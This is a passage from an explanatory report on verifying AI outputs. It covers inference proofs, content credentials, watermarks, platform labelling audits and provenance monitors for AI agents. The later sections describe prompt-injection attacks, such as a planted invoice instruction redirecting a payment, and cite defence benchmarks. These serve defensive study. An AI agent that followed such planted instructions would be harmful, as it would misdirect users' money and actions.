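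DiFR works around this by measuring how far each token is from the one the checker would have chosen. For every possible next token i, the model calculates a score ℓᵢ. Many systems choose the token by adding random noise and taking the highest total,

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they get the same noise, so an honest provider's totals should differ from the checker's only through rounding.

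The checker feeds the whole reply into the trusted copy and calculates the totals at each position. The difference score is the checker's highest total minus its total for the token the provider chose. Suppose the checker gets 9.41 for "30", 9.40 for "thirty" and 6.20 for "60". If the provider chose "thirty", the difference is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it chose "60", the difference is 3.21, which rounding almost certainly can't explain.

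In the tests, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The checker averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs. With 300 tokens, this method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one mixture-of-experts model, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a small change in temperature when the honest runs came from different kinds of processor, because those runs already varied too much.

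The provider needs no extra computing, and the checker needs one pass over each reply. That pass is faster than writing the reply, since the model can process all the tokens at once. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations and can detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. But the provider has to store and send these records, and they don't show that the provider chose the words by the agreed procedure.

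Karvonen and colleagues stress that both versions require the weights. Customers can use either version for open models, and companies can use either to check their own servers. A customer of a closed model would have to rely on an auditor with access to a trusted copy of the weights.

### Trusting a chip

With secure hardware, the outsider relies on a chip's signed statement about which software ran on which data. This is called attestation, though Wang and Wu use that word for checking a fact against its source. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each program before loading it. It then signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. The outsider can check the signature and compare the hashes with those of approved software. If that software hashes the model's weights before loading them, the signed statement can cover the weights as well.

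The same mechanism can protect the weights. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, describes a 2025 design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs in which a server releases decryption keys only to a machine whose measurements match. The designers called it a sketch of early research.

Because the chip runs the ordinary model, nobody has to convert it to whole numbers or prove each multiplication. But the outsider must trust the manufacturer's keys and the chip's internal software. According to noze, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its H100 processors protect against. This exclusion matters because the provider or its cloud company usually controls the building that houses the machine. Song adds that this approach ties a provider to particular processors.

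### Extending proofs to training and evaluation

A proof of training would deal with some of the questions that a proof of inference leaves open. It would certify that a declared procedure, applied to a committed dataset, produced the committed weights. Four related methods connect different things:

| Method | What it binds together | Scale of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The final weights and a saved history of training | Small image classifiers |
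| Proof of training data | The final weights and a declared dataset | Language models with about 100 million weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Committed weights and data, without revealing either | Parts of the calculation, on models with over a billion weights |
| Attested audit | The weights, the test and the score | A prototype using Llama 3.1 |

In proof-of-learning, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A checker reruns a few of these intervals and tests whether the results are close enough to the next saved weights. The comparison needs a tolerance because training has the same rounding problem as inference. Proof of training data uses similar records to test whether the developer left out documents or added undeclared ones.

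Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow to cover every step of a large training run. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving the calculations of models with one to two billion weights on a 512-token piece of text took 41 to 59 seconds. Proving time increased only 8.3-fold when the number of weights increased 104-fold. But the OLMo training set mentioned earlier has 4.6 trillion tokens, or about nine billion such pieces. At 41 seconds each, proving them one after another would take more than 11,000 years, even without proving the calculations that update the weights. Designs for large training runs therefore check randomly chosen steps.

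If such proofs became practical, developers could use them to demonstrate repairs that are now hard to verify. For example, a company could prove that it had retrained its model on a dataset without a particular set of pirated books, instead of asking an auditor to infer this from the model's behaviour. The dataset could still contain paraphrases of the books. The proof also wouldn't show that the remaining documents were true, and a dataset with 250 poisoned pages would pass if the developer had accurately declared its contents.

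In an attested audit, secure hardware loads the model and the test questions, runs the test, and signs the score along with hashes of the model and questions. This lets the company keep its weights secret from the auditor, who can also keep the questions secret from the company. The signature guarantees that this model got this score on this test, but the auditor still has to show that the test measures something important.

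### Confirming that the audited model is in service

The strongest case for this work is that proofs of inference can be combined with an audit. Suppose an auditor tests a model for dangerous behaviour, and every answer comes with a proof against the commitment c. The auditor publishes c with the results, and the company then gives its customers proofs against the same c. Anyone can compare the two commitments to confirm that the audited weights are producing the customers' replies, even though neither the auditor nor the customers have seen those weights.

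A company could falsify an ordinary log, because it writes the log itself, but to fake a proof it would have to break the cryptography. The method would prevent what Anchuri and colleagues call fairwashing, in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and gives users a biased one. It would also let auditors detect the silent updates that outsiders currently can't see. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Constantin gives the example of a regulator checking that a provider's chips are running approved models.

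Proving every reply would take too much computing at FlashProve's current speed, but an auditor could demand proofs for replies chosen at random after the provider has sent them. If the provider had used another model for 5 per cent of its replies, an auditor who chose 100 at random would have about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of picking none of those. Proving 1 per cent of replies would still add 72 to 94 per cent to the provider's computing. The provider would also have to keep the prompts and other details needed to produce the proofs.

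The comparison can detect changes only to what the commitment covers. If c fixes only the weights, the company could give the audited model new instructions without changing c. The experiments with the owl-loving teacher showed that instructions alone can change how a model behaves. FlashProve-Next also includes the hidden instructions and the sampling rule in the commitment, so changing the instructions changes the commitment, and the auditor can decide whether the earlier results still apply.

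A user who wants to check a proof also needs the exact prompt and reply. When the tenant pastes "30 days" into a group chat, the neighbours get neither the rest of the exchange nor the proof. Signed metadata, which is more common for images and video, is meant to solve this by attaching the record of origin to the file.

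## Do watermarks and signed credentials show who made an output?

Two methods are meant to keep some information about an output's origin attached to it when people copy or share it. Content credentials are signed metadata stored in a file, while a watermark is a hidden pattern in the words, pixels or sound.

### Inside a content credential

The main standard for content credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Sony. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera to support it was a Leica released in October 2023.

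Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with such a camera. The camera's software writes statements about the picture, called assertions. They might give the time and the camera model, and identify a sensor as the source of the image. Another assertion contains a hash of the image. The software then bundles the assertions into a claim, signs it with a secret key and stores everything in the picture file.

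The signature comes with a certificate in which an outside authority confirms whose key it is. A higher authority vouches for that authority, and the chain ends at one that appears on a published list of trusted authorities. Web browsers use the same system to check that they have reached the right website.

At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture. If the editing software supports the standard, it checks the camera's credential, adds an assertion about the crop, hashes the new version and signs it. It keeps the camera's credential as the record of an "ingredient". When the picture is online, a reader's software can recompute the hash, check the signature and look up the signer on the trust list. The reader's software usually can't repeat the check on the uncropped picture, because the published file doesn't usually contain it. As C2PA explains, the reader has to rely on the editing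 software's record that the original passed the check when the editor opened it.

AI image generators can sign their output in the same way, with an assertion that a model produced it.

### Whose signature is it?

A valid credential, like the signature on a chatbot's reply, shows who signed the claims and that the file has not changed since, but not that the claims are true. A signed picture can also mislead, because a camera would sign a photo of a flooded street even if the photographer had flooded it with a fire hose.

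C2PA acknowledges that provenance alone can't establish whether content is true, but its explainer describes a badge that labels a verified file "authentic". In the standard, that word describes facts that software can verify nobody has tampered with. Many readers would take it to mean that the events shown in the file really happened.

A court or regulator may not be able to question the signer, because in the core standard the signer is typically a camera or a program. The coalition behind the standard leaves out personal identity to protect privacy. In one of its examples, a human rights defender films police violence, and an organisation removes the defender's details before releasing the footage.

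Publishers can add their names to a credential with a second signature. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes how a named person or organisation can use this signature to endorse specific claims in the credential. IPTC, the standards body for news media, has a certificate for verified news publishers that works with the identity assertion. A press regulator might learn from the basic credential only which camera and software were involved, but the newspaper's identity assertion would also show which newsroom to ask about the flood.

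All this assumes that the checks work as intended. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that the current standard does not meet its own integrity claims and that approved checking tools sometimes disagree. They therefore advise against relying on the standard yet for journalism or legal evidence.

### A watermark made of word choices

Credentials are little help in tracing a chatbot's reply. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that text can carry a C2PA credential only in formats with room for metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents. A watermark in the wording can survive copying and pasting.

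In a well-known watermarking design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the model's vocabulary at random into two lists. It adds a small bonus to the score of every token on one list before choosing the next token. The division changes with each new token, so no word is favoured throughout, and the text looks ordinary to a reader.

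Suppose "must" and "should" are equally likely to come next, and only "must" is on the favoured list. A bonus of 1 multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7, which raises its probability from 50 to 73 per cent. The bonus matters much less when one word is already nearly certain. If the favoured word starts at 1 per cent and the other at 99 per cent, the bonus raises the favoured word to only about 2.7 per cent. Factual answers therefore carry a weaker watermark than essays or stories, where the next word is less predictable.

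To test a passage, a detector uses the key to reconstruct the lists and counts how many tokens are on the favoured one. Let T be the number of tokens, G the number of favoured ones, and γ the share of the vocabulary on the favoured list. In text from a writer who has never seen the key, about γT tokens should be favoured by chance. The test measures how far G is above that, in standard deviations:

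z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

In a passage of 100 tokens, with half the vocabulary favoured at each token, chance alone would give about 50 favoured tokens. If the detector counts 70, z = (70 − 50) / √25 = 4. Only about one in 25,000 unmarked passages would reach 70 if each token were an independent trial. Repeated phrases break that assumption, so a well-designed detector counts each one only once.

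Short passages give much weaker evidence. In a passage of 20 tokens, the same share of favoured tokens would be 14, and a count that high occurs by chance about 6 per cent of the time. A phrase such as "30 days" is far too short to test.

Rewriting also weakens the result. If someone rewrites half of the 100-token passage, the untouched half should have about 35 favoured tokens, but the new half will have only about 25. The total falls to 60 and z to 2, a score that unmarked text reaches about 3 per cent of the time. Young and colleagues conclude that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing and work less well on short passages.

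### Tool, company or user?

When text is watermarked using a key, a high detection score shows that the text probably came from software using that key. If only one company uses the key, and only for one model, the score identifies both. Detection requires the key but not the model, and the company will probably want to keep the key secret. An outsider would then have to trust the company's test of whether its model wrote a passage.

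A company could try to identify users by giving each customer a different key. But testing a passage against a million keys creates a million chances of a false match. With the 100-token passage and a threshold of 70, about 40 customers would match by accident. With 200 tokens and a threshold of 140, the expected number of accidental matches falls to about 0.01. Without separate keys, the company would have to search its logs for the passage, if it had kept them. Either method identifies only the account that generated the text, which may not belong to the person who published it.

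Watermarks for images and video don't always identify the company whose AI made the file. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, in files from OpenAI and Runway as well as Google's Gemini. So a positive SynthID result by itself is evidence that AI was involved, but not evidence that the AI was Google's.

| | Content credential | Watermark |
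|---|---|---|
| False alarms | An accidental match is practically impossible | A small rate, which depends on the detector's threshold |
| Loss in ordinary use | Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it | Often survives uploading in images and video; paraphrasing weakens it in text |
| What it identifies | The device or program that signed, and a publisher that adds its own signature | A tool or group of tools that uses the watermark |
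| What its absence shows | Very little | Very little |

Young and colleagues rate signed credentials, but not watermarks, as resistant to forgery. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. For example, a politician could benefit if a real but embarrassing recording appeared to carry an AI mark.

A watermark can carry a reference number that leads to an online copy of a file's signed credential, so software can recover the credential after a website strips it from the file. Young and colleagues recommend combining the two methods this way. They think fingerprinting, which looks for similar files in a database, is too unreliable for public verdicts but useful to investigators who can examine each possible match.

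### Do platforms keep and display the information?

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. Only 169 received an AI label. In a test that year, recorded in the AI Incident Database, the Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open. All eight platforms removed the video's credential.

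Two audits in 2026 used a wider range of material. In March, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues generated 17 files with ten AI tools, uploaded them to four platforms and checked for labels 24 hours later.

| Platform | Labelled in March | Labelled in September |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
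| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Labelling appears to have improved, especially on Instagram, but the two audits used different AI tools and the second was small. Some of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues counted were also hard to find, because Instagram and YouTube put certain labels only in a post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

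Many of the failures in March came from incompatible formats. IPTC says that Meta's AI tool marked its images with an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA credentials. Instagram apparently read the ordinary field but not the credentials, and LinkedIn did the opposite. Pinterest read both, but couldn't interpret the version of the C2PA standard that Google used. In these cases users saw no label, even though every company could say it had adopted a recognised standard.

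Adopting the right standard didn't guarantee a label in September. TikTok lists C2PA metadata among its detection methods, but it labelled neither the image nor the video from OpenAI, whose output carries that metadata. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect had survived. Only TikTok consistently added its own credentials to the files it labelled, so that the information could stay with the files when they were shared elsewhere.

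These tests used files that nobody had tried to disguise. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 ordinary posts and examined 500 by hand. Among those they found by searching for sensitive topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump, they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning fabrications that could pass as genuine. Only 14 had a platform label. There may have been more deepfakes, because the reviewers counted only posts with clear signs of fabrication. Platforms had labelled five posts as AI even though the reviewers found no clear sign of it.

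### What people infer from a label

An AI label describes how an image was made, but people may read it as a judgment of whether the accompanying claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested this with 1,354 people from the United States and the European Union. Each participant judged whether the claims in 24 simulated social media posts were true. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images, with six posts for each combination.

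One group saw no labels. In a second group, every AI image carried the label "AI-Generated". In a third, a third of the posts were mislabelled, so that some AI images had no label and some human-made ones did. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none:

| Claim | Image | Effect of labels |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | People believed it less, as intended |
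| True | AI-generated | People believed it less |
| False | Human-made | People believed it more |
| True | Human-made | No clear difference |

The intended benefit was small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9 per cent of the time when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it did not. The side effects outweighed this gain. On a standard measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, where 0 means guessing, they scored 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. That difference is tiny and only just statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that labels did not make people better judges overall.

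The third group continued to rely on the labels even though many were wrong. False claims with unlabelled AI images would therefore be particularly likely to mislead people on a platform that labels only some of its AI content, as the audited platforms do. Participants were also poor at noticing labelling errors. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67 per cent thought they had seen an unlabelled AI image. About three-quarters of the people who saw labels nevertheless wanted them on real platforms.

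The experiment asked people to look for false claims, which they may not do while scrolling through a feed. The researchers also had to write new captions for the true claims with AI images, because they couldn't find enough real examples. But other studies have found similar reactions. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw an article labelled as AI-generated. The label lowered their rating of the article's accuracy but had limited other effects.

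The extra belief in unlabelled falsehoods resembles the implied truth effect, which researchers first found with fact-checking warnings. When only some posts carry a warning, people assume that the rest have passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that this happens even after researchers explain the labelling policy. However, Altay and Gilardi found no similar effect when they put AI labels on news headlines. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that images may affect people differently from text.

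People's trust in an item also depends on what they think the other items are. In an earlier experiment, Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles written by humans and told some of them that AI had written the profiles. This reduced trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles.

A platform could instead label posts that are likely to mislead, however they were made. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews experiments that compared such labels with labels about AI origin. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but labels about AI origin alone had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with them. Warnings about potential harm were better at discouraging people from spreading misinformation. Somebody has to judge the content before a platform can add such a warning, because credentials and watermarks don't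 show whether a post is misleading.

### Certifying genuine material

Someone who wants to deceive people has reason to remove an AI mark or use a tool that doesn't add one, while a news agency wants its credential to survive. Many broadcasters and governments have therefore turned to certifying genuine material instead of marking everything synthetic. Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, call "certifying reality itself" a priority.

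The British government began a trial of signed credentials in October 2026. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced that officials would sign some of their digital content over the following weeks, so that the public, journalists and fact-checkers could confirm that it came from the government and that nobody had misleadingly altered it. People can check a file with free tools, such as one from Adobe. The credentials should help a journalist who has the original file and doubts that it is official, but they will help less when someone sees a copy on a platform that has removed them or doesn't think to check.

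News organisations are trying to sign video, which passes through many more systems than a photograph. In September 2026, Sony and Reuters presented a way to keep credentials on near-live footage through editing and distribution (Priestley, 2026, *Sony, Reuters partner on 'world-first' near-live workflow integrating C2PA metadata and TAMS*). The French news agency AFP plans to finish a trial system for signed video in early 2027. One of its executives wants to watermark all content, whether or not AI made it, according to a Japanese trade report (久遠, 2026, *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*).

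Broadcasters compared their experiences at a summit in Tokyo on 13 October 2026, which the journalist Nobuyoshi Kodera covered for ITmedia News (小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*). Kodera writes that people had expected credentials to expose fakes, but AI video has become so realistic that the pressing question is now how to sign real footage. Disinformation aimed at Ukraine's public broadcaster was one of the cases that showed this.

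The broadcasters want "glass to glass" coverage, from the camera lens to the viewer's screen, but they are far from reaching it. In 2025, Sony released the first camcorder that supports the standard, but newsrooms also use footage from many other cameras. Adobe Premiere can handle credentials, but most specialist news-editing programs can't. The credentials would also have to survive the station's video servers, archives and encoders, the broadcast signal, and the television. 小寺 lists practical steps, including requiring new equipment to support the standard and measuring how many credentials survive the station's own workflow.

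Certifying genuine material also raises the question of how to treat media without credentials. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that removing metadata will remain worthwhile unless people treat its absence as suspicious, which would require credentials on all content, synthetic or not. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials. It doesn't want a two-tier system in which unsigned files are automatically less trusted.

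The more widely honest people use credentials, the more strongly a missing one suggests that an output is fake. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 videos, 900 are genuine, 100 are fake, and no fake has a valid credential. If 10 per cent of the genuine videos have credentials, 910 videos lack one, and 100 of those are fake. A missing credential then raises the chance that a video is fake only from 10 to 11 per cent. If 95 per cent of the genuine videos have credentials, only 145 videos lack one, and the chance rises to 69 per cent.

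A missing signature would then be useful evidence, but the other 45 unsigned videos would still be genuine. Many might come from people with old phones, or from witnesses who removed the metadata for their safety. Young and colleagues add that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance without secure hardware, so people with the cheapest equipment would find it hardest to prove their footage was real.

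Some psychological evidence supports certifying genuine footage. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an analysis of 67 papers that found people are more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. A reliable sign that footage is genuine could reduce some of that doubt, and YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" on videos whose credentials support it. But the researchers' own experiment tested only AI labels, so it doesn't show whether people would also take such a notice as proof that the caption is true. That would be a serious mistake with old footage, because a genuine video of a flood from five years ago could carry a valid credential while someone presents it as today's news.

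## Can provenance checks stop an unjustified action by an AI agent?

Credentials and logs help people judge an output that already exists, which can be too late if the software also acts. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, meaning programs that send emails, edit files or make payments. If an agent pays a fraudster, an accurate record of the payment doesn't bring the money back. Some researchers therefore check provenance before a tool runs, and refuse the action if an important value came from the wrong source.

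Provenance checks are mostly designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text together, and may follow either.

### Labelling the parts of a payment

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B. The invoice contains a planted instruction to pay account C instead. Suppose the invoice arrived by email and is for £1,200. If the agent follows the planted instruction, it will call the payment tool to send £1,200 to account C. Both values came from the email, but only the account is a problem, because the user had already chosen the account and expected the agent to take the amount from the invoice.

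A monitor called PACT, which Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, treats the two values differently. It gives each value v a label with three parts:

π(v) = ⟨O, τ, B⟩.

O is the set of origins, τ is a level of trust, and B lists any conditions still to be met. From highest to lowest, the levels of trust are trusted constants, the user, the output of an internal tool, and external material such as emails. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the label

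⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩.

If the agent builds a payment reference from the user's words and the invoice number, the reference has both origins and the lower of their two trust levels. Security clearances in a database combine the same way.

Each tool has a contract that gives every argument (an input such as the recipient) a role and a minimum level of trust. The contract can also forbid particular origins. A recipient is a "target", which determines where something goes, while the body of an email is "content". Just before the tool runs, the monitor compares each label with the contract. The payment contract might give these results:

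| Argument | Value | Origin | Trust | Minimum trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Account C | Email | External | User | Fails |
| Amount | £1,200 | Email | External | External | Passes |

One failure is enough to block the payment. If the model had entered account B, which the user supplied, the call would have passed.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the general idea of provenance checks to information-flow control, which Denning described in 1976. Fan and colleagues prove that no monitor that makes one decision about a whole call can handle every case, and they say earlier monitors for agents work this way. For example, an email tool might receive two calls. In the legitimate call, the user names the recipient and a web page supplies the text. In the attack, the web page supplies both. A monitor that blocks every call containing external data will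 block the legitimate email, and one that permits external data will let the attacker's through.

The labels also have to persist through intermediate steps. If the agent runs the email through a summarising tool, the account number may be given the higher trust of an internal tool's output. PACT keeps the email in the number's set of origins, so a contract that forbids emails as an origin still blocks the payment. In a controlled test, removing this feature reduced security from 100 to 80 per cent.

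### How PACT performed

The team began with 17 scenarios in which every label was correct. PACT allowed all nine legitimate actions and blocked all eight attacks. A simplified version of CaMeL, an earlier system, blocked six of the legitimate actions. A simplified version of FIDES, another earlier system, blocked three and allowed five of the attacks. These results mostly illustrate the proof, because the team built the scenarios around calls that mix trusted and untrusted data.

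AgentDojo is a harder test that simulates banking, office work, Slack and travel booking, with 97 ordinary tasks and 27 that an attacker tries to insert. In this test, the software had to work out the contracts and labels itself.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Attacks resisted, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 92.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 88.9% |
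| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% |

CaMeL and PACT both resisted every attack, according to the paper's results table, although its text says PACT resisted 96.3 per cent with Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus. PACT completes more work than CaMeL at about the same level of security. The undefended models fell for only one to three of the 27 attacks, and they completed between 2 and 15 more of the 97 ordinary tasks than models using PACT. Whether PACT is better than no defence therefore depends on how much harm the attacks would have done.

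Fan and colleagues also ran PACT for a week on 280 tool calls. It blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. Writing the contracts had taken 75 minutes.

### Guessing where a value came from

In the paper's results, the "LLM Reasoning Bottleneck" named in its title is working out where a value came from and deciding what role an argument has. Given correct labels and roles, the comparison is simple and takes less than a millisecond.

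Labels are a problem because a language model doesn't carry them from input to output as a database would. It reads the request and the email together, then writes an account number as new text with no label. PACT has to infer the label afterwards. It looks first for an exact match in what the user supplied, then for one in the outputs of earlier tools, and then for a simple transformation of a known value. If the origin of a recipient or a command is still unclear, PACT gives it low trust. For less sensitive arguments, it uses another language model to infer the origin.

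On 20 real tools, PACT identified the origin correctly 77.4 per cent of the time and the role 87.1 per cent. Mistakes about roles mostly blocked legitimate work. The most dangerous error was trusting a tool's output too much, because no later check corrected it. Systematic mistakes did more damage than random ones. In a simulation, security was still 88 per cent when half the roles were wrong at random, but it fell to 40 per cent when every target was mislabelled as content.

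Correctly matching a value to the user's input doesn't show that the user authorized the action. Read literally, PACT's matching rule would give the user's label to an account number the user mentioned only to forbid paying it, as in "never pay account C".

### Checking permission as well as origin

An agent often needs values from untrusted sources to do useful work. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can learn the file's name only from its search results. If those results also contain a request to copy the report to a stranger, the agent should use the file name, which fills in a detail of the task, and ignore the request, which would extend the task beyond what the user authorised.

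Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, measured how much this distinction matters. Their system combines two checks. A path check blocks a risky call if untrusted or protected data can reach it, and an authority check compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the user's request. They tried the checks separately and together on a sample of AgentDojo cases, using the model Qwen-3.8-27B:

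| Checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path only | 0% | 13.6% |
| Authority only | 0% | 64.6% |
| Both | 0% | 65.2% |

The path check stopped the attacks by blocking most of the agent's work. The authority check was just as secure in this test and far less disruptive, so knowing that untrusted data had reached a call added almost nothing. On a sample of AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent discovers as it works, the path check alone reduced the completion rate from 66.7 per cent to zero. The full system completed 33.3 per cent of the same sample, although it lowered the completion rate on the whole benchmark by only about three percentage points.

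In the worst group of AgentDojo attacks for each of three 2026 models, the full system cut the attack success rate from between 48 and 100 per cent to between 0 and 8.1 per cent. But to keep useful work going, the tested version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the user's request authorises it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of separation from untrusted data may not cover those calls. The system also tracks only the data flows that developers described to it, and it can miss a secret that the model paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

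A strict list of approved payees is simpler, but it can block a legitimate first payment to a new payee. In the tests reported in *aiAuthZ* (2026), this cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100 to 80 per cent. The list added no protection in these tests, because both models resisted every attack without it. The tests had only 20 cases per condition and one type of attack, which may explain why the models looked so much safer than those in the PACE tests.

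Refusing the payment to account C also leaves the invoice unpaid. Yan and colleagues therefore have their controller compare the proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing or paying account B. The controller learns from past outcomes which choice is better instead of following a fixed rule about origins, so it can't offer a guarantee like PACT's.

### When a passed check goes out of date

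A value can have the right origin and still be the wrong basis for an action. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes a woman, Oma, who is renewing her passport with an agent's help. The app checks her photograph and form, and she confirms the draft. The agent records that the draft is ready, but she then edits a required field.

After the agent edits the draft, the message saying that the earlier version passed is still in its context. The message came from the app's own checker, so an origin label would mark it as equally trustworthy before and after the edit. It is still true of the version the app checked, but it doesn't justify submitting the edited one. The truth maintenance programs of the 1970s would have withdrawn a conclusion when an assumption behind it failed. Alglave and Cousot instead keep the old result as a historical fact and stop the agent from using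 it as evidence for a new action.

Their safeguard applies separate checks before it lets the agent mark a draft as ready:

| Check | What it tests | First draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether sources and accepted rules support what the message asserts | Passes | Fails: nothing supports "the edited draft is ready" |
| Current evidence | Whether a later event has invalidated the evidence | Passes | Fails: the form check concerns the old draft |
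| Authority | Whether the right person has authorised the action | Passes: Oma confirmed this draft | Fails: she hasn't confirmed the new one |
| Effect | Whether the policy permits the change the action would make | Passes | Passes |

A statement passes the claim check only if it has supporting evidence and no contrary evidence. This matters because, in one version of the example, a model given the same context can report either draft as ready. The safeguard accepts the report about the first draft and rejects the report about the second.

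When the safeguard blocks an action, it can show which check failed, such as a form check that a later edit made out of date. This is more useful to Oma than a refusal with no reason, because she can see that the app needs to check the form again.

### What the safeguard can't see or verify

Suppose Oma edits the draft and nothing records the edit. The log is then the same as if she had changed nothing. Alglave and Cousot prove that a safeguard can accept all the right actions and no wrong ones only if situations it can't distinguish always require the same decision. Here the edited and unedited drafts require different decisions, but a safeguard that sees only the log must accept both or refuse both. More reasoning about the same log won't help, so the app needs another observation, such as a check of the current draft at the moment of submission.

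The developers of the application also have to supply:

- the rules of the domain, such as what makes a passport photograph valid
- what each message means and which claim it asserts
- which sources support which claims
- which events make which evidence out of date
- whose authority each action needs, and which effects are acceptable.

The framework doesn't verify the inputs it uses to reach a verdict, so its guarantee is conditional, like Wang and Wu's soundness theorem. If the developers forget that replacing the photograph invalidates the photograph check, the old result will still count as current. PACT also depends on correct contracts and labels.

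There is little evidence yet of how the framework would perform in practice. In a trial with two synthetic passport files, the software exported the current draft and refused to export the edited one. In another test with eight prepared cases, the full set of checks accepted all three valid actions and rejected all five invalid ones. Checks of only permissions and the event record's accuracy accepted four of the five invalid actions. Neither test used a live language model, so the results can't show how often the safeguard would block legitimate work.

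### False values from approved sources

Suppose a fraudster phones the user, pretends to be the supplier, and persuades the user to type in account C. The account number would then have the user's label, and PACT would let the payment through. PACT would also allow the payment if the email inflated the amount from £1,200 to £12,000, because the contract accepts amounts from external documents. A spending limit might catch the larger sum. The contract could also require the user to approve every amount, but then the user would have to read each invoice, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to take over.

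Fan and colleagues state that PACT's guarantee does not cover harmful text in a permitted field or attacks that make the agent choose a dangerous tool. On Agent-SafetyBench, which tests a broader range of risks, PACT blocked 74.7 per cent of unsafe cases and allowed only 39.3 per cent of legitimate ones. It blocked about 90 per cent of the cases involving loss of property but only 48 per cent of those involving misinformation, where the danger comes from the text's content.

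If an agent used the housing office's outdated page to write to tenants, the page would also pass a check of its origin. Alglave and Cousot's checks could stop the letter, but only if somebody had first added the new law to the accepted rules or recorded it as an event that makes the page outdated.

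## Who keeps the records, and have they been used to hold anyone to account?

Suppose an agent did send every tenant the housing office's outdated notice period. A tribunal hearing their complaints would want to know which page the agent had read and who had approved its use. It could find out only if someone had kept the records and it had the power to demand them. European and Californian laws now require some AI records, but mostly for particular kinds of system or content.

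### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits. The provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A regulator can obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

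The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider must work out which events matter for spotting risks and monitoring the system.

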